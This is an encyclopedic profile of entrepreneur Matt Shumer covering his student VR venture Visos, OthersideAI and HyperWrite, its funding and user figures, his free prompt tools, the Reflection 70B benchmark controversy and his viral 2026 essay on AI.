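# Matt Shumer's career: student ventures, HyperWrite and AI commentary

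## Who is Matt Shumer, and what did Shumer build as a student?

Matt Shumer is an American entrepreneur who co-founded OthersideAI, the company behind the AI writing assistant HyperWrite, in 2020. He later gained a large audience on the social network X as a commentator on AI. His speakers' bureau, the Harry Walker Agency, describes him in *Matt Shumer* as OthersideAI's former chief executive. He is best known for "Something Big Is Happening", a February 2026 essay that likened the state of AI to the weeks before Covid-19 took hold. X's counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views two days after he posted it, according to QOSHE's copy of the interview *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, called the essay's tone and most of its conclusions irresponsible.

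Shumer spent most of two years at Syracuse University, in upstate New York, trying to build a virtual-reality (VR) headset. OthersideAI later built its first product on GPT-3, a language model, which is an AI system that can write because it was trained to predict what comes next in text. The company used GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. In November 2020 it announced a $2.6 million seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors, as Hatem reported in *LaunchPad Startup OthersideAI Receives $2.6 Million in Seed Funding* (2020).

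### Ventures before university

Shumer comes from Long Island and started an online shop at the age of twelve, which would have been around 2012, since Shumer was 26 in February 2026. The story comes from *Matt Shumer is bringing virtual reality to healthcare* (Pamidi, 2020), a profile by a fellow student who wrote for the university's startup centre. Other ventures followed, including online platforms where regional suppliers could organise their stock and a marketplace for buyers and sellers. Pamidi names none of them and gives no sales figures, so these claims seem to rest on what Shumer told a sympathetic interviewer, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

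The details of FURI are less certain. AI Speakers Agency's *Matt Shumer*, a booking page, lists it among the companies he founded and calls it a sports lifestyle brand. According to The Org's *Matt Shumer*, a business directory entry, he ran FURI for two and a half years and then sold it. But that entry dates the founding of OthersideAI to 2018, two years too early, and places the start of FURI after the headset company. That order leaves no time for FURI, since OthersideAI followed the headset company almost immediately.

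The only founding date, 2016, comes from *Matt Shumer*, an entry in Dealroom's startup database, and is for a company called FURI Sport. That may be somebody else's company. A New York tennis brand is also called FURI Sport, and *Style Points*, a column on Tennis.com, identifies Erick Mathelier as its co-founder. Dealroom could easily have confused Shumer's brand with its better-known namesake. A start in 2016 and a sale two and a half years later would fit Shumer's last years of school, but the two figures come from separate, unreliable profiles. Pamidi, who covered the early businesses, does not mention FURI. Shumer probably did have a sports brand of that name, but its dates, size and sale remain unconfirmed.

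### From a household headset to a medical one

Shumer got the idea for the headset in high school. He tried an HTC headset with friends at a mall near home and was fascinated by the immersion, Pamidi writes. He then read up on the industry and found it "very primitive". In April 2018 he pitched his own headset at a high-school competition, then set the idea aside until university, according to BookScouter's write-up of a podcast interview from his second year there.

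At Syracuse, where he enrolled in the Whitman School of Management, Shumer took the idea to the LaunchPad, a startup centre in the university's Bird Library that is open to students, staff and alumni. It is part of a network of campus centres that the investment firm Blackstone's charitable foundation runs with Techstars, which mentors young startups. Shumer founded his company in his first year, 2018–19, and worked with the LaunchPad on a business model and a product roadmap, as Hatem reported in *Whitman School's Matt Shumer Selected for Blackstone LaunchPad Techstars Summer 2019 Lift* (2019).

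He first named the company OptechVR and aimed it at the home market. Sam Hollander, an advertising student who lived in the same entrepreneurship-themed student community, joined a few months in to do the marketing and then moved towards operations. *OptechVR (Now Visos)*, an undated profile of Hollander, describes the goal as the easiest headset in the world to use, and one cheap enough to become an everyday household item "like an Xbox". According to BookScouter, this version was also meant to have social features. Shumer and the team soon dropped it because they decided they could not compete with the technology companies already in that market. Their decision seems reasonable, since a couple of first-year students were planning to make a headset that was cheaper and easier to use than those from firms such as Oculus.

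So they turned from households to organisations as customers. By July 2019 Hatem was describing an "enterprise-scale" platform, and Shumer was looking for electrical, mechanical and software engineers to build it. According to BookScouter, the intended buyers wanted VR for industrial training, education, medical simulation or design. Shumer argued that existing headsets either cost too much and were awkward to use, or lacked the visual quality that a serious simulation needs.

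Medicine was one of several uses for the product at this point, and later became the company's only focus. Hatem's *Matt Shumer '22 Selected to Showcase His Innovations in Several National Events* (2019), published by the university's news service on 12 December 2019, still called the product an enterprise system. Syracuse University Libraries' *Syracuse University startups at 2020 Consumer Electronics Show* (2020) called it a "medical VR system" on 6 January 2020. The decision probably took longer than the four weeks between these articles, since Pamidi describes Shumer marketing several uses to several kinds of customer before settling on health care. BookScouter says Shumer went into VR because of its medical promise, but that looks like hindsight given the Xbox comparison.

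James Carver, a finance and public relations student, joined as head of business development in the autumn of 2019. He explained the medical design to Howard (2020) in *James Carver '20, bringing VR to health care*. The headset would fit different head sizes and be easy to clean between patients. The software would link many headsets together so that staff could load material onto all of them at once from a management platform. Consumer headsets have to be loaded one at a time, which doctors do not have time to do. These requirements are sensible, but they are mostly about running many headsets in a hospital, and a maker of consumer headsets could have met a good part of them with new software and a wipeable face pad.

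Shumer's list of uses in Syracuse University Libraries' *Visos wins Syracuse campus InVenture Prize* (2020) included pain management, surgical training, therapy, rehabilitation and palliative care. Carver added post-traumatic stress disorder and anxiety. In the boldest claims, Carver told Howard that visual stimulation can act on the same type of neurons as an opioid drug, without the risk of addiction, and Pamidi wrote that VR had a "scientific basis" for preventing opioid addiction and combating Alzheimer's disease. Howard mentions "numerous case studies", but neither Howard nor Pamidi names a study or reports a test of the Visos headset on a patient. The claims are also about VR in general, so even if they were true, they would give a hospital no reason to choose this headset over another.

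### Why the hardware was hard

Shumer preferred working with software, and Pamidi counts building a working physical prototype among the biggest problems the team had to overcome. A software founder can release a rough version and fix it the same evening, but a headset needs parts and electrical, mechanical and software work that all fits together before anyone can try it on. That takes money early, and Pamidi says the first funding was also hard to get. There was also little experience with the technology outside gaming to learn from. The team coped by being "very scrappy", in Shumer's words, and a Techstars mentor supplied some of the technical expertise it lacked.

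The best first-hand account of Visos's search for investors comes from Mat, a startup scout for investors, in *Case Study*. Mat met Shumer around the start of February 2020 at a pitch competition at Arizona State University, where Visos had an exhibit. The two got on well, and Mat sent Shumer's pitch deck to several investors. One took a meeting, but none would take the risk on VR, which Mat thought reasonable because many firms had already lost money on it. BookScouter says Visos was "in partnership with investors and several large companies", which is hard to reconcile with Mat's account. Mat's account is more reliable, since he was trying to raise the money and BookScouter names none of the partners.

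### The prizes

Visos did much better with judges than with investors. In 2019 Shumer won Syracuse University Student Entrepreneur of the Year at the Panasci Business Plan Competition. That summer Blackstone and Techstars picked OptechVR/Visos as one of seven university teams for LaunchPad Lift, a ten-week mentoring programme. According to Hatem, they judged teams on their business model, stage and coachability, and Blackstone's foundation was to give each venture a $10,000 grant on finishing.

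In January 2020 Shumer and Carver went to CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, where their venture was one of six from the LaunchPad student network in a "Student Startup Showdown" on the Techstars stage. On 21 February Visos won the $5,000 campus InVenture Prize, sponsored by M&T Bank, from among 18 applicant teams. The win qualified it for a contest among the 15 universities of the Atlantic Coast Conference, with a televised final scheduled for 15 April. Shumer was also due to compete at Texas Christian University on 24 and 25 April, but by then Covid-19 had emptied Shumer's campus.

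The grant and the InVenture Prize total $15,000, which is useful to a student but very little for a company that has to manufacture a device. Much of the recognition also came from closely connected organizations. The LaunchPad network ran Lift and chose the ventures for CES, and the Syracuse LaunchPad, where Shumer was a mentor, coordinated the campus InVenture contest and helped prepare its competitors. The InVenture panel did include outside judges, but they were judging a student's pitch and promise, and a hospital's purchasing department would have applied different criteria.

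### How Visos ended

On 30 March 2020 Pamidi wrote that Visos was a couple of months away from having a commercial product ready, and that Shumer expected headsets in hospitals across the country within a few years. BookScouter had also announced that the company was about to deploy its first headset. It is hard to know how seriously to take these claims, because eight days before Pamidi's profile, Howard wrote that Shumer and Carver were still pitching to investors, building the team and planning how to bring the product to market. Companies sometimes ship a product at that stage, but rarely when it is their first piece of medical hardware and they have almost no money.

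No known record shows that Visos ever shipped a headset or signed up a hospital. *Miles Feldstein '23 on product and building a team* (Linehan, 2020) describes how the work stopped. Feldstein, a first-year student who had worked on Visos with Shumer during 2019–20, recalled spending endless hours in the LaunchPad for the three weeks before the university sent everyone home. Health-care spending then went to protective equipment, ventilators, testing and intensive-care beds, and medical VR had to wait. The team "hit pause" on Visos, and Shumer and Feldstein founded OthersideAI on 1 July 2020.

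Linehan mainly blames the pandemic for Visos's troubles. Shumer agrees that Covid made it very hard to raise money for the company or grow it, but says the investors who declined had a more basic objection to VR itself. Both accounts can be true. Together they suggest that Visos was short of money before it lost its customers, and that it might well have stalled even without the pandemic.

Visos was very probably never acquired. According to The Org, a larger corporation bought it after two years, but The Org doesn't name the buyer. Neither Linehan nor Mat mentions a sale, although both wrote admiringly about the founders and had every reason to include one. Mat put this part of the story under a heading that begins "The Failure". Shumer's own website, in a copy from June 2026, lists neither Visos nor FURI.

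### Did Shumer graduate?

Shumer almost certainly did not graduate from Syracuse. Newsday, the Long Island newspaper, reported in 2023 that he left in 2020, his sophomore year, to start OthersideAI in his parents' home in Melville. Mat, writing about a year and a half after their first meeting, called him "a Syracuse dropout".

The university's own publications seem to conflict with Newsday. In November 2020, when Shumer would have been in his third year, Hatem still wrote of "students Matt Shumer '22 and Miles Feldstein '23". This does conflict with Newsday, but only slightly. A class year such as '22 marks the year a student is due to finish, and a university news writer may well keep using it for someone who has stopped attending. Shumer may also have been on leave, or still formally enrolled, that autumn. In February 2021, Syracuse University Libraries' *OthersideAI Showcased at SXSW*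 (2021) credited the company to "two students and an alumnus". That phrase is easy to explain, because it describes who they were when they created the company the summer before.

Later wording from the same university suggests that Shumer did not graduate. On 22 April 2022, Syracuse University Libraries' *Jason Kuperberg '18 joins the LaunchPad as Alumni Entrepreneur in Residence* (2022) referred to Shumer and Feldstein as "former Whitman students". The class of 2022 had not yet had its May graduation, and Feldstein's class had another year to go, so "former" can hardly mean that they had finished. In December 2023, when Forbes put Shumer and Kuperberg, the third co-founder, on its 30 Under 30 list, Syracuse University's *Former Blackstone LaunchPad Duo Shine in Forbes 30 Under 30 Awards* (2023) gave Kuperberg a class year but said only that Shumer "was a student" at Whitman, although universities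 like to claim successful graduates.

AI Speakers Agency, however, credits Shumer with a degree in Entrepreneurship and Emerging Enterprises. Whitman does have a programme by that name, and Pamidi described Shumer as studying entrepreneurship as a sophomore, so someone probably mistook a field of study for a qualification. The same page says Shumer developed "Llama 3 70B", which is a Meta model, so its writer was not checking closely. Shumer's own website claims no degree. The only open question is when he formally withdrew, which was some time between the spring of 2020 and April 2022.

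## How did OthersideAI begin, and what did HyperWrite become?

Shumer and Feldstein were already exploring the idea behind OthersideAI when they paused Visos. They founded OthersideAI on 1 July 2020 and a few days later tweeted a demonstration, which Linehan says millions of people saw. By November, nearly 10,000 people were waiting to try a tool that turned rough notes into finished emails, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

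Shumer and Feldstein spent that summer building the product in the LaunchPad's SummerStart accelerator. Jason Kuperberg, a 2018 biotechnology graduate who had gone on to work at Stanford, was a judge. According to *Jason Kuperberg ’18 on building communities* (Appello, 2020), the LaunchPad's director had often told Kuperberg about Visos and had urged the three to meet. Feldstein pitched to the panel over Zoom while Shumer watched. Shumer then messaged Kuperberg in the private chat, and the three met the next day. A later Syracuse University article wrongly described Kuperberg as a student participant in the accelerator. According to that article, OthersideAI's technology helped write it, which may explain the error.

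Shumer, who was 20 and on a gap year from Syracuse, was chief executive and worked from his parents' house in Melville. Newsday reported in November 2020 that Feldstein developed the product and Kuperberg designed the user experience. Feldstein had taught himself to code, mostly from YouTube, and had published several phone apps. Kuperberg set up every new tester personally so that they would come to him with problems. This was good for feedback, but in October the company was adding only about 20 users a week. At that rate, a waiting list of 10,000 would have taken almost ten years to clear.

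It is not clear when Feldstein left. Syracuse University Libraries named all three founders in February 2021, when the company was a finalist in the startup contest at the SXSW festival. An April 2022 notice from the Libraries still named Feldstein and said Kuperberg led growth, marketing and operations. But the notice reuses whole sentences from Appello's 2020 profile, so its mention of Feldstein may have been out of date. By December 2023 the university credited the company to Shumer and Kuperberg alone, so Feldstein had most likely left by then.

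### What early access to GPT-3 meant

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta for approved developers (OpenAI, 2020). In July it began "drip-feeding" GPT-3 to selected applicants, according to *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. By late September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

A place in the test was valuable because a startup could not have made such a model itself. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), about ten times as many as the Microsoft model that was the largest in February 2020. OpenAI acknowledged that models of this size took a lot of expertise to deploy and were very expensive to run. With the API, OthersideAI could leave that work to OpenAI. The company still had to write a browser extension and work out what text to send to the model, but four people could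 do that. OthersideAI also avoided the hardware problems that had slowed Visos.

OthersideAI (2020) called itself one of the first companies with access to the API. The claim is plausible, since the founders tweeted their demonstration in the same month that OpenAI began letting people in. But GeekWire named two other startups, Compose.AI and Magic Email, that were already generating emails with GPT-3. OthersideAI's head start over developers without access lasted about sixteen months, until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 and let developers in any supported country sign up.

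### How a few notes became an email

The first version, Quick Response, was a Google Chrome extension that worked inside Gmail. New users submitted two old emails as samples of their style, Newsday reported in 2020. They then typed a few bullet points whenever they wanted to write an email, and the software returned a full draft.

It could do this because GPT-3 continues whatever pattern it finds in a prompt, the text that a developer sends it. OpenAI described this as a way to "program" the model with just a few examples. OthersideAI's actual prompts are not known, but an invented case shows the principle. Suppose Dana has supplied two short emails that both open with "Hi" and close with "Cheers, Dana". The prompt begins with those emails, each below a set of notes that it might have come from. Dana's new notes come next: "Tom, can't do Thursday, Friday 2pm?, need Q3 figures first". The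 prompt stops where the third email should begin, and GPT-3 fills the gap:

> Hi Tom, thanks for your message. I'm afraid I can't do Thursday, as I'll be travelling. Could we meet on Friday at 2pm instead? It would also help to have the third-quarter figures beforehand. Cheers, Dana

GPT-3 retains nothing about Dana from the samples. They are part of the text it is continuing, so the software has to send them again each time. Dana also never mentioned travelling. The model generated that reason because emails that turn down a date usually give one.

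According to GeekWire, OthersideAI's own software analysed the notes and added relevant content, passed the result through GPT-3, and then fixed remaining problems. It also removed names and other identifying traits that might lead to biased text. A user who disliked the result could press "Generate" again for another version.

The user still had to decide what to say, catch invented details like Dana's trip and send the message. Shumer did not want people to use the tool for everything, and told GeekWire that writing with a lot of nuance and thought was better done by hand. The company said the software could cut the time people spent on email by 75%. *Announcing OthersideAI*, a post by its lead investor, Madrona, said testers got through their inboxes four times faster, which is the same saving. Neither the company nor Madrona gave a measurement to support the figure. The tool would save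 little time on Dana's email, because the notes already contain much of the message and the draft needs checking. It probably saved more on longer routine emails.

Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, told Newsday that people who received such emails might wonder whether the sender had written them or software was impersonating the sender.

### The cost of depending on OpenAI

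OpenAI could also end the business. It reviewed every application before launch and cut off any it found to be causing harm, including spam, and a tool that writes emails quickly could easily be used for spam. It helped that OthersideAI's users wrote the notes and sent the emails themselves, because OpenAI considered human involvement one of the things that made an application safer. Shumer said OthersideAI was working closely with OpenAI to keep spammers out. The company also gave OpenAI data on how it used GPT-3.

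Competition was the bigger long-term danger. OthersideAI had no model of its own, so OpenAI or anyone else with access to the same model could build something similar. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could turn notes into an email for free.

OthersideAI found a second supplier in Cohere, a Toronto company that also sells access to language models. By March 2023 it claimed to be one of the biggest customers of both suppliers, according to its press release in MarTech Series, *OthersideAI Raises $2.8M to Make Writing Faster and Easier with Personalized AI*. A second supplier helps protect a company if the first withdraws access or raises its prices, but it does little to protect against a supplier that has become a competitor.

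### From email to a general writing tool

HyperWrite dates from early 2021, and OthersideAI relaunched it in early 2022 as a Chrome extension that adapted to each user. Besides handling email, it could draft newsletters, summarise or edit a text, and write the opening paragraph of an academic essay. When replying to an email, it read the earlier messages in the thread, so the user no longer had to put all the context into the notes. Limited use was free, and by 2023 subscriptions cost $19.99 or $49.99 a month.

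Users could also describe a kind of text and get a custom template for it, which they could share with others. According to the March 2023 press release, these templates would eventually do things on the web as well as write, such as managing a calendar or ordering food. Shumer said the goal was an assistant that could do anything a person can do online "without any human intervention". This was more ambitious than anything HyperWrite had done, and it made mistakes more serious, because a user can correct a bad draft before sending it, but an unwanted plane ticket costs money.

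### The Personal Assistant

Shumer showed an early version of this assistant to a reporter over Zoom in 2023. It was an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in steps. According to VentureBeat's *HyperWrite unveils breakthrough AI agent that can surf the web*, it went to the Domino's Pizza website, looked up an address and began an order, but the demonstration ended before it entered a credit card number. This was probably in April, since VentureBeat was writing during the first excitement over the agents AutoGPT and BabyAGI. However, The Decoder, a German AI news site, dates the unveiling to the end of June.

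OthersideAI at first let only selected testers use the agent. Shumer explained to VentureBeat that people might misuse it to break into company websites or spread spam, and that it might buy something without a well-meaning user's permission. The company therefore monitored the early testers and let them verify card transactions before the agent submitted them. Shumer told Newsday, "We could roll this out faster", but said that doing so would not be right for society.

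Shumer acknowledged that the agent made mistakes. Niranjan Balasubramanian, an AI researcher at Stony Brook University, expected two sorts of error in systems like this. They get individual steps wrong and sometimes make things up, and they can also follow an instruction too literally. Asked for the cheapest flight, an agent might book one with a three-day layover. Errors in single steps matter more than they seem to, because they add up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. (Those numbers are an illustration. OthersideAI gave no success rate.)

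After a short cautious phase, OthersideAI launched the assistant publicly on 3 August 2023. Product Hunt's *Personal Assistant by HyperWrite* (2023) carried the slogan "Self-driving mode for your browser" and a promise that it could do anything a human can do online, "hands-free". These claims fit badly with Shumer's description a few months earlier of an agent that checks with its user. The company may have made the assistant much more reliable in the meantime, but it published nothing that would let an outsider tell.

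Both the launch page and Shumer called it the first agent of its kind, but there were earlier ones. The startup Adept had demonstrated a similar system, ACT-1, in September 2022. In *The Self-Operating Computer Framework*, a post on HyperWrite's own blog, OthersideAI developer Josh Bickett (2025) describes a 2021 demonstration in which a GPT-3 agent browsed the web and bought a pair of AirPods. Shumer's wording to VentureBeat, the first "user-friendly" agent to operate a browser, is easier to defend because "user-friendly" is hard to test.

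### Later agent products

On 2 August, the day before the public launch, Shumer announced Agent-1, a model that was to power the assistant. This was a change for a company that had always rented its models. Shumer said Agent-1 was already "well above previous state-of-the-art" and that it put its capacity into reasoning instead of stored knowledge. His evidence was a short video of it operating a Google Cloud dashboard. The Decoder noted that he had provided no scientific paper or other support for the claims. A maker chooses which attempt to film, so one video is very weak evidence of how often Agent-1 worked, though it may have been a good model. A year later, Shumer faced much harder questions about his evidence for another model, Reflection 70B.

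Bickett's own project was easier to check because anyone could download the code and try it. In November 2023 OthersideAI released the Self-Operating Computer Framework, free software that lets a model that can interpret images, such as GPT-4 with vision, operate a whole computer. VentureBeat's *The ‘self-operating’ computer emerges* traces the idea to a night when Bickett was up feeding a newborn daughter. By April 2025 the project had 9,564 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark code they like, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The code had last been changed in February.

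Prometheus Root's profile of Shumer also lists Agent Trainer and Agent Studio, two products for customising agents. The profile is a weak source and gives no details, so it is hard to know whether many people used either product. In January 2025 OpenAI, which supplied OthersideAI, announced Operator, an agent with its own browser. This was the second time OpenAI had sold a product that did much the same job as OthersideAI's own.

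### HyperWrite in 2026

HyperWrite is once again mainly a writing tool. In July 2026 AI Agent Store's *HyperWrite AI Agent* described its current focus as writing and research assistance, and GetApp, a software directory, called it a writing assistant in September. Agentic Directory, which scores how independently products can act, gave it one point out of four for autonomy. It found a mention of experimental agent features but no description of them. Directories often copy from one another and from company websites, and NeuronFeed still credits HyperWrite with agents that browse and act for the user. But Shumer's own website also calls it an "ai writing assistant", and he had good reason to advertise an agent if it was still important.

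HyperWrite now finds sources and adds citations as well as drafting and rewriting text. In September 2026, Toolradar reported an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from 126 reviews on two sites, a small number of reviews for a product whose maker claims millions of users.

### Funding

Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm that invested early in Amazon, led OthersideAI's $2.6 million seed round in November 2020, with Active Capital, Hustle Fund and Chapter One also investing. Madrona rarely made seed investments outside the Pacific Northwest, but it had been looking to back a company in this kind of AI and met the founders in August, about a month after they started. OthersideAI then had four employees and planned to have 15 within a year. It had seven in 2023, and RankmyAI, another directory, listed it with two to ten in September 2026.

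The company disclosed a second round of $2.8 million in March 2023. According to its press release, Cortical Ventures and Active Capital led the round together, and Madrona took part as an existing investor. StartupIntros, a funding database, names the founders of those two firms, Pat Matthews and Igor Taber, as the leaders. NeuronFeed names Madrona as the leader, which is almost certainly wrong. Cohere's three co-founders also invested. One of them, Aidan Gomez, publicly praised the Personal Assistant at its launch, and The Information pointed out that he was both an investor in HyperWrite and one of its suppliers.

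The two rounds add up to $5.4 million, the total Newsday reported. Other sources give $5.8 million. The extra $400,000 may be the further funding that Shumer told Newsday was still to be announced. It may instead be a small investment made between the rounds, since Syracuse University Libraries put the company's funding at "close to $3 million" by April 2022.

Newsday also reported an implied valuation of about $50 million, which is the price investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares. If that figure includes the new money, they bought only about 5.6% of OthersideAI. The valuation therefore reflects what a few investors thought the company might become, and nobody had offered $50 million for all of it. The investment came in the spring after ChatGPT appeared, when investors were putting a lot of money into AI.

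### Revenue and users

All the published figures for users and revenue come from the company, including those that reached the public through Forbes.

| When | Users | Revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nearly 1 million to date; nearly 200,000 active in the previous month | No figure | MarTech Series |
| 2023, after the March round | "Well over 1 million" | "In the millions" | Newsday |
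| December 2023 | Nearly 2 million | On track for $1 million in 2023 | Syracuse University, citing Forbes |

The revenue figures are hard to reconcile. "Revenue is in the millions" would normally mean at least $2 million a year, but Shumer may have been adding up all the company's revenue since 2021 or projecting a good month over a whole year. The Forbes figure is probably more accurate for 2023, because it is more specific and covers a stated year, and because a company hoping for a place on a list of successful founders has no reason to understate its sales.

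The user counts are consistent but can easily mislead, because "users" seems to mean everyone who had ever tried HyperWrite. In early 2023, only about one in five of them was active in a given month, and far fewer paid. About 4,200 subscribers, roughly 0.2% of two million users, would bring in $1 million if they stayed on the $19.99-a-month plan for a full year. The actual number depends on discounts and on how many people chose the more expensive plan, but it was probably in the thousands. That is a respectable small business, though $50 million was fifty times its expected revenue for the year.

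### The Forbes listing

Forbes put Shumer, then 23, and Kuperberg, 27, in the consumer technology category of its 2024 30 Under 30 list. Qwoted's *Jason Kuperberg* appears to reproduce the entry, which describes HyperWrite as a tool for writing anything from birthday cards to essay outlines. According to the entry, the two were working on an agent that could book a flight or order a pizza, and their backers included the investment firm WndrCo and Kendrick Lamar, presumably the rapper.

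According to Syracuse University, Forbes receives up to 20,000 nominations a year for its lists and considers funding, revenue, scale and growth potential, among other things. Selection was competitive, and the company had raised funding. But the entry attributes the figures of two million users and $1 million in revenue to the company, so a place on the list does not confirm either number.

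## How did Shumer gain a large audience on X, and how reliable has the commentary been?

Shumer's following on X began with demonstrations of GPT-3, such as the July 2020 tweet that introduced OthersideAI. He gained more followers by giving away software and testing new AI models as soon as they came out. A June 2026 listing showed about 368,000 followers, though it's hard to tell how many followed him only after the February essay.

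The model reviews gave people a reason to keep following him. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Fortune's shortened version of the essay, Shumer (2026) invited readers to follow his account because he tests every major release and shares "what's actually worth using". He sometimes gets models before the public does, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), a summary of an interview on a technology talk show. Early access allows quick reviews, but a reviewer who depends on AI companies for it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

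### The free tools

His best-known free tool is gpt-prompt-engineer, which automates the search for a good prompt. Prometheus Root's profile describes it as a tournament with Elo rankings, the system used in chess. The user describes a task, such as writing product descriptions for a shop, and supplies a few test cases. A language model writes candidate prompts, and the program runs each one on the test cases. A model then compares the outputs of two prompts at a time and picks the better output. Each result changes both prompts' ratings, and the prompt with the highest final rating wins.

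Under Elo, the winner of a comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. If the maximum transfer is 32 points, a prompt that beats an equally rated one gains 16. A prompt that beats one rated 400 points higher gains about 29, whereas the higher-rated prompt would have gained only about 3 by winning. Comparing pairs suits writing because it is easier to say which of two product descriptions is better than to give each a mark out of 100.

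Comparing every pair of prompts gets expensive, since ten prompts make 45 pairs, and testing each pair on five cases takes 225 comparisons. The judge is also a language model, so the winning prompt depends on which outputs that model picks. If it tends to pick long answers, the tool will find a prompt that produces them.

Shumer says the project has more than 15,000 stars on GitHub, which would make it considerably more popular than OthersideAI's Self-Operating Computer Framework. He also released gpt-llm-trainer, which generates training examples from a description of a task and uses them to adapt a model to that task. AutoRL, a later collaboration with the startup OpenPipe, does something similar with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to Shumer, AutoRL gained about 1,000 stars in a few days and became the "#1 project on GitHub". He presumably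 means GitHub's list of trending projects, because his own prompt tool had fifteen times as many stars.

### Groq and Rork

On his website, Shumer offers to "use my audience to shift startup trajectories" and gives two outside companies as examples. Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, was an "unknown startup" until he posted a viral tweet about it, after which its valuation more than doubled. He says 25,000 developers joined Groq because of the tweet. The founders of Rork were "nearly broke" before another viral tweet, and then raised a $2.8 million seed round from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

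The only evidence that his posts caused any of this is Shumer's own word. Groq's valuation did rise from about $1.1 billion in 2021 to $2.8 billion in August 2024, but in those years ChatGPT appeared and investors became desperate for alternatives to Nvidia's chips. A popular post may well have brought Groq thousands of developers, since its fast demonstration was free to try, but it is much less likely to have persuaded large investors to double what they would pay. The Rork claim is more believable, because one good week of publicity can save a tiny company that is running out of money.

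Shumer does not say in his list of successes whether he held shares in Groq or Rork when he praised them. He should, because he also invests in startups, and followers would want to know whether he was recommending a company as a customer or as a shareholder. The same question had already caused him trouble over Reflection 70B.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Shumer announced Reflection 70B on X as "the world's top open-source model". He said it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's free Llama 3.1 70B, meaning that the existing model had been trained further on new examples. These taught it to write a first answer, look for mistakes and correct them. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) shows it naming Venus as the planet closest to the sun, then correcting its answer to Mercury. Shumer claimed that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o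 on several standard tests. He promised a larger version the following week, which he expected to be even better.

The idea was reasonable, and other researchers had already published versions of it. But the claimed gains were far larger than theirs, as the investment firm Air Street pointed out in *Reflections on Reflection*.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, reported its first result on 7 September. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the published model did no better than the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than the Llama 3.1 model it was supposedly built on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024). He then gave Artificial Analysis API access to a private version, which did better but not as well as he had claimed. The testers could not tell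 which model they were using.

New uploads did not settle the matter either. Artificial Analysis found that the latest public version was again much worse than the private one. Another tester, Kristoph, found it roughly level with Llama 3.1 70B in most subjects and about 3% better in maths. The Artificial Analysis post is quoted, along with Kristoph's results, in gileneo's *Report* (2024), a discussion on Hugging Face, where Shumer had released the model.

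On 8 September an X user called Shin Megami Boson accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community". Users had noticed that the private API sometimes identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, and sometimes left out the word "Claude". They suspected it was passing their questions to Claude. Air Street Press treats this as fact. Sahil Chaudhary, who founded the data company Glaive and ran the API, denied using any other company's model or filtering out words.

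Shumer apologised two days later: "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project, and I am sorry." Chaudhary admitted he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. In *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*, clem, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed deleting the "world's top" claim and the chart of scores from the model's page.

Chaudhary published his post-mortem at the start of October and blamed a bug in the code that scored the tests, as described in VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). With the bug fixed, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, which means about six times as many wrong answers. Both corrected scores are Glaive's own, so they are not independent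 evidence that the model was good.

The bug also does not explain what Artificial Analysis had found. Glaive's corrected MMLU score was 90.9%, slightly higher than the 89.9% Shumer had announced, but outsiders had seen the model do worse than Llama 3.1 on the same exam. Different instructions to the model might account for part of that gap. Or the files Glaive released in October may have differed from the September ones. One Reddit user suspected this, noting that a month was long enough to train a replacement, but had no proof.

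The most convincing evidence against the original scores comes from Shumer, who had every reason to hope they would hold up. According to Summiz Holo's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, a machine-made summary of his post-mortem, he retrained the model from scratch with Glaive's data and scripts and got much lower results than he had announced. He also admitted, according to the summary, that he had no direct access to the training or the finished model and did not check Chaudhary's results thoroughly before the launch. At the time he had sounded much more closely involved, telling the reporter of VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), "We trained five iterations of the model over three weeks."

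The announced scores were wrong, and Shumer broadcast them to a large audience without checking them. The private API performed so differently from the model he had published that it probably was not serving that model, at least some of the time. Nobody has shown that Shumer knew this. Chaudhary said that Shumer had no access to the API's code or servers, which would make carelessness the likelier explanation for Shumer's part, but Chaudhary was not a neutral witness.

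When Shumer released the model, he did not mention that he had invested in Glaive, by his account a small amount. Yet he told his followers that Glaive was "the reason this worked so well", and the model's page urged other developers to use it. He later said that he had disclosed the investment on an earlier occasion, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024). That may be true, but someone reading only the launch post would not have known that he partly owned the company it promoted.

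### "Something Big Is Happening"

Shumer's February 2026 essay reached far more people. It had 50 million views by 11 February, and Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening* later gave a reported figure of more than 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the number who read all 5,000 words must be much smaller.

Shumer argues from his own work, saying he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find the app finished, tested and usually perfect. He says programmers have felt this first because AI companies concentrated on code, which helps them build the next AI. OpenAI had described GPT-5.3 Codex as instrumental in creating itself. Shumer also cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete on its own by how long they would take a person. A set of reading notes also called *Something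 Big Is Happening* reports his claim that this length doubles every four to seven months.

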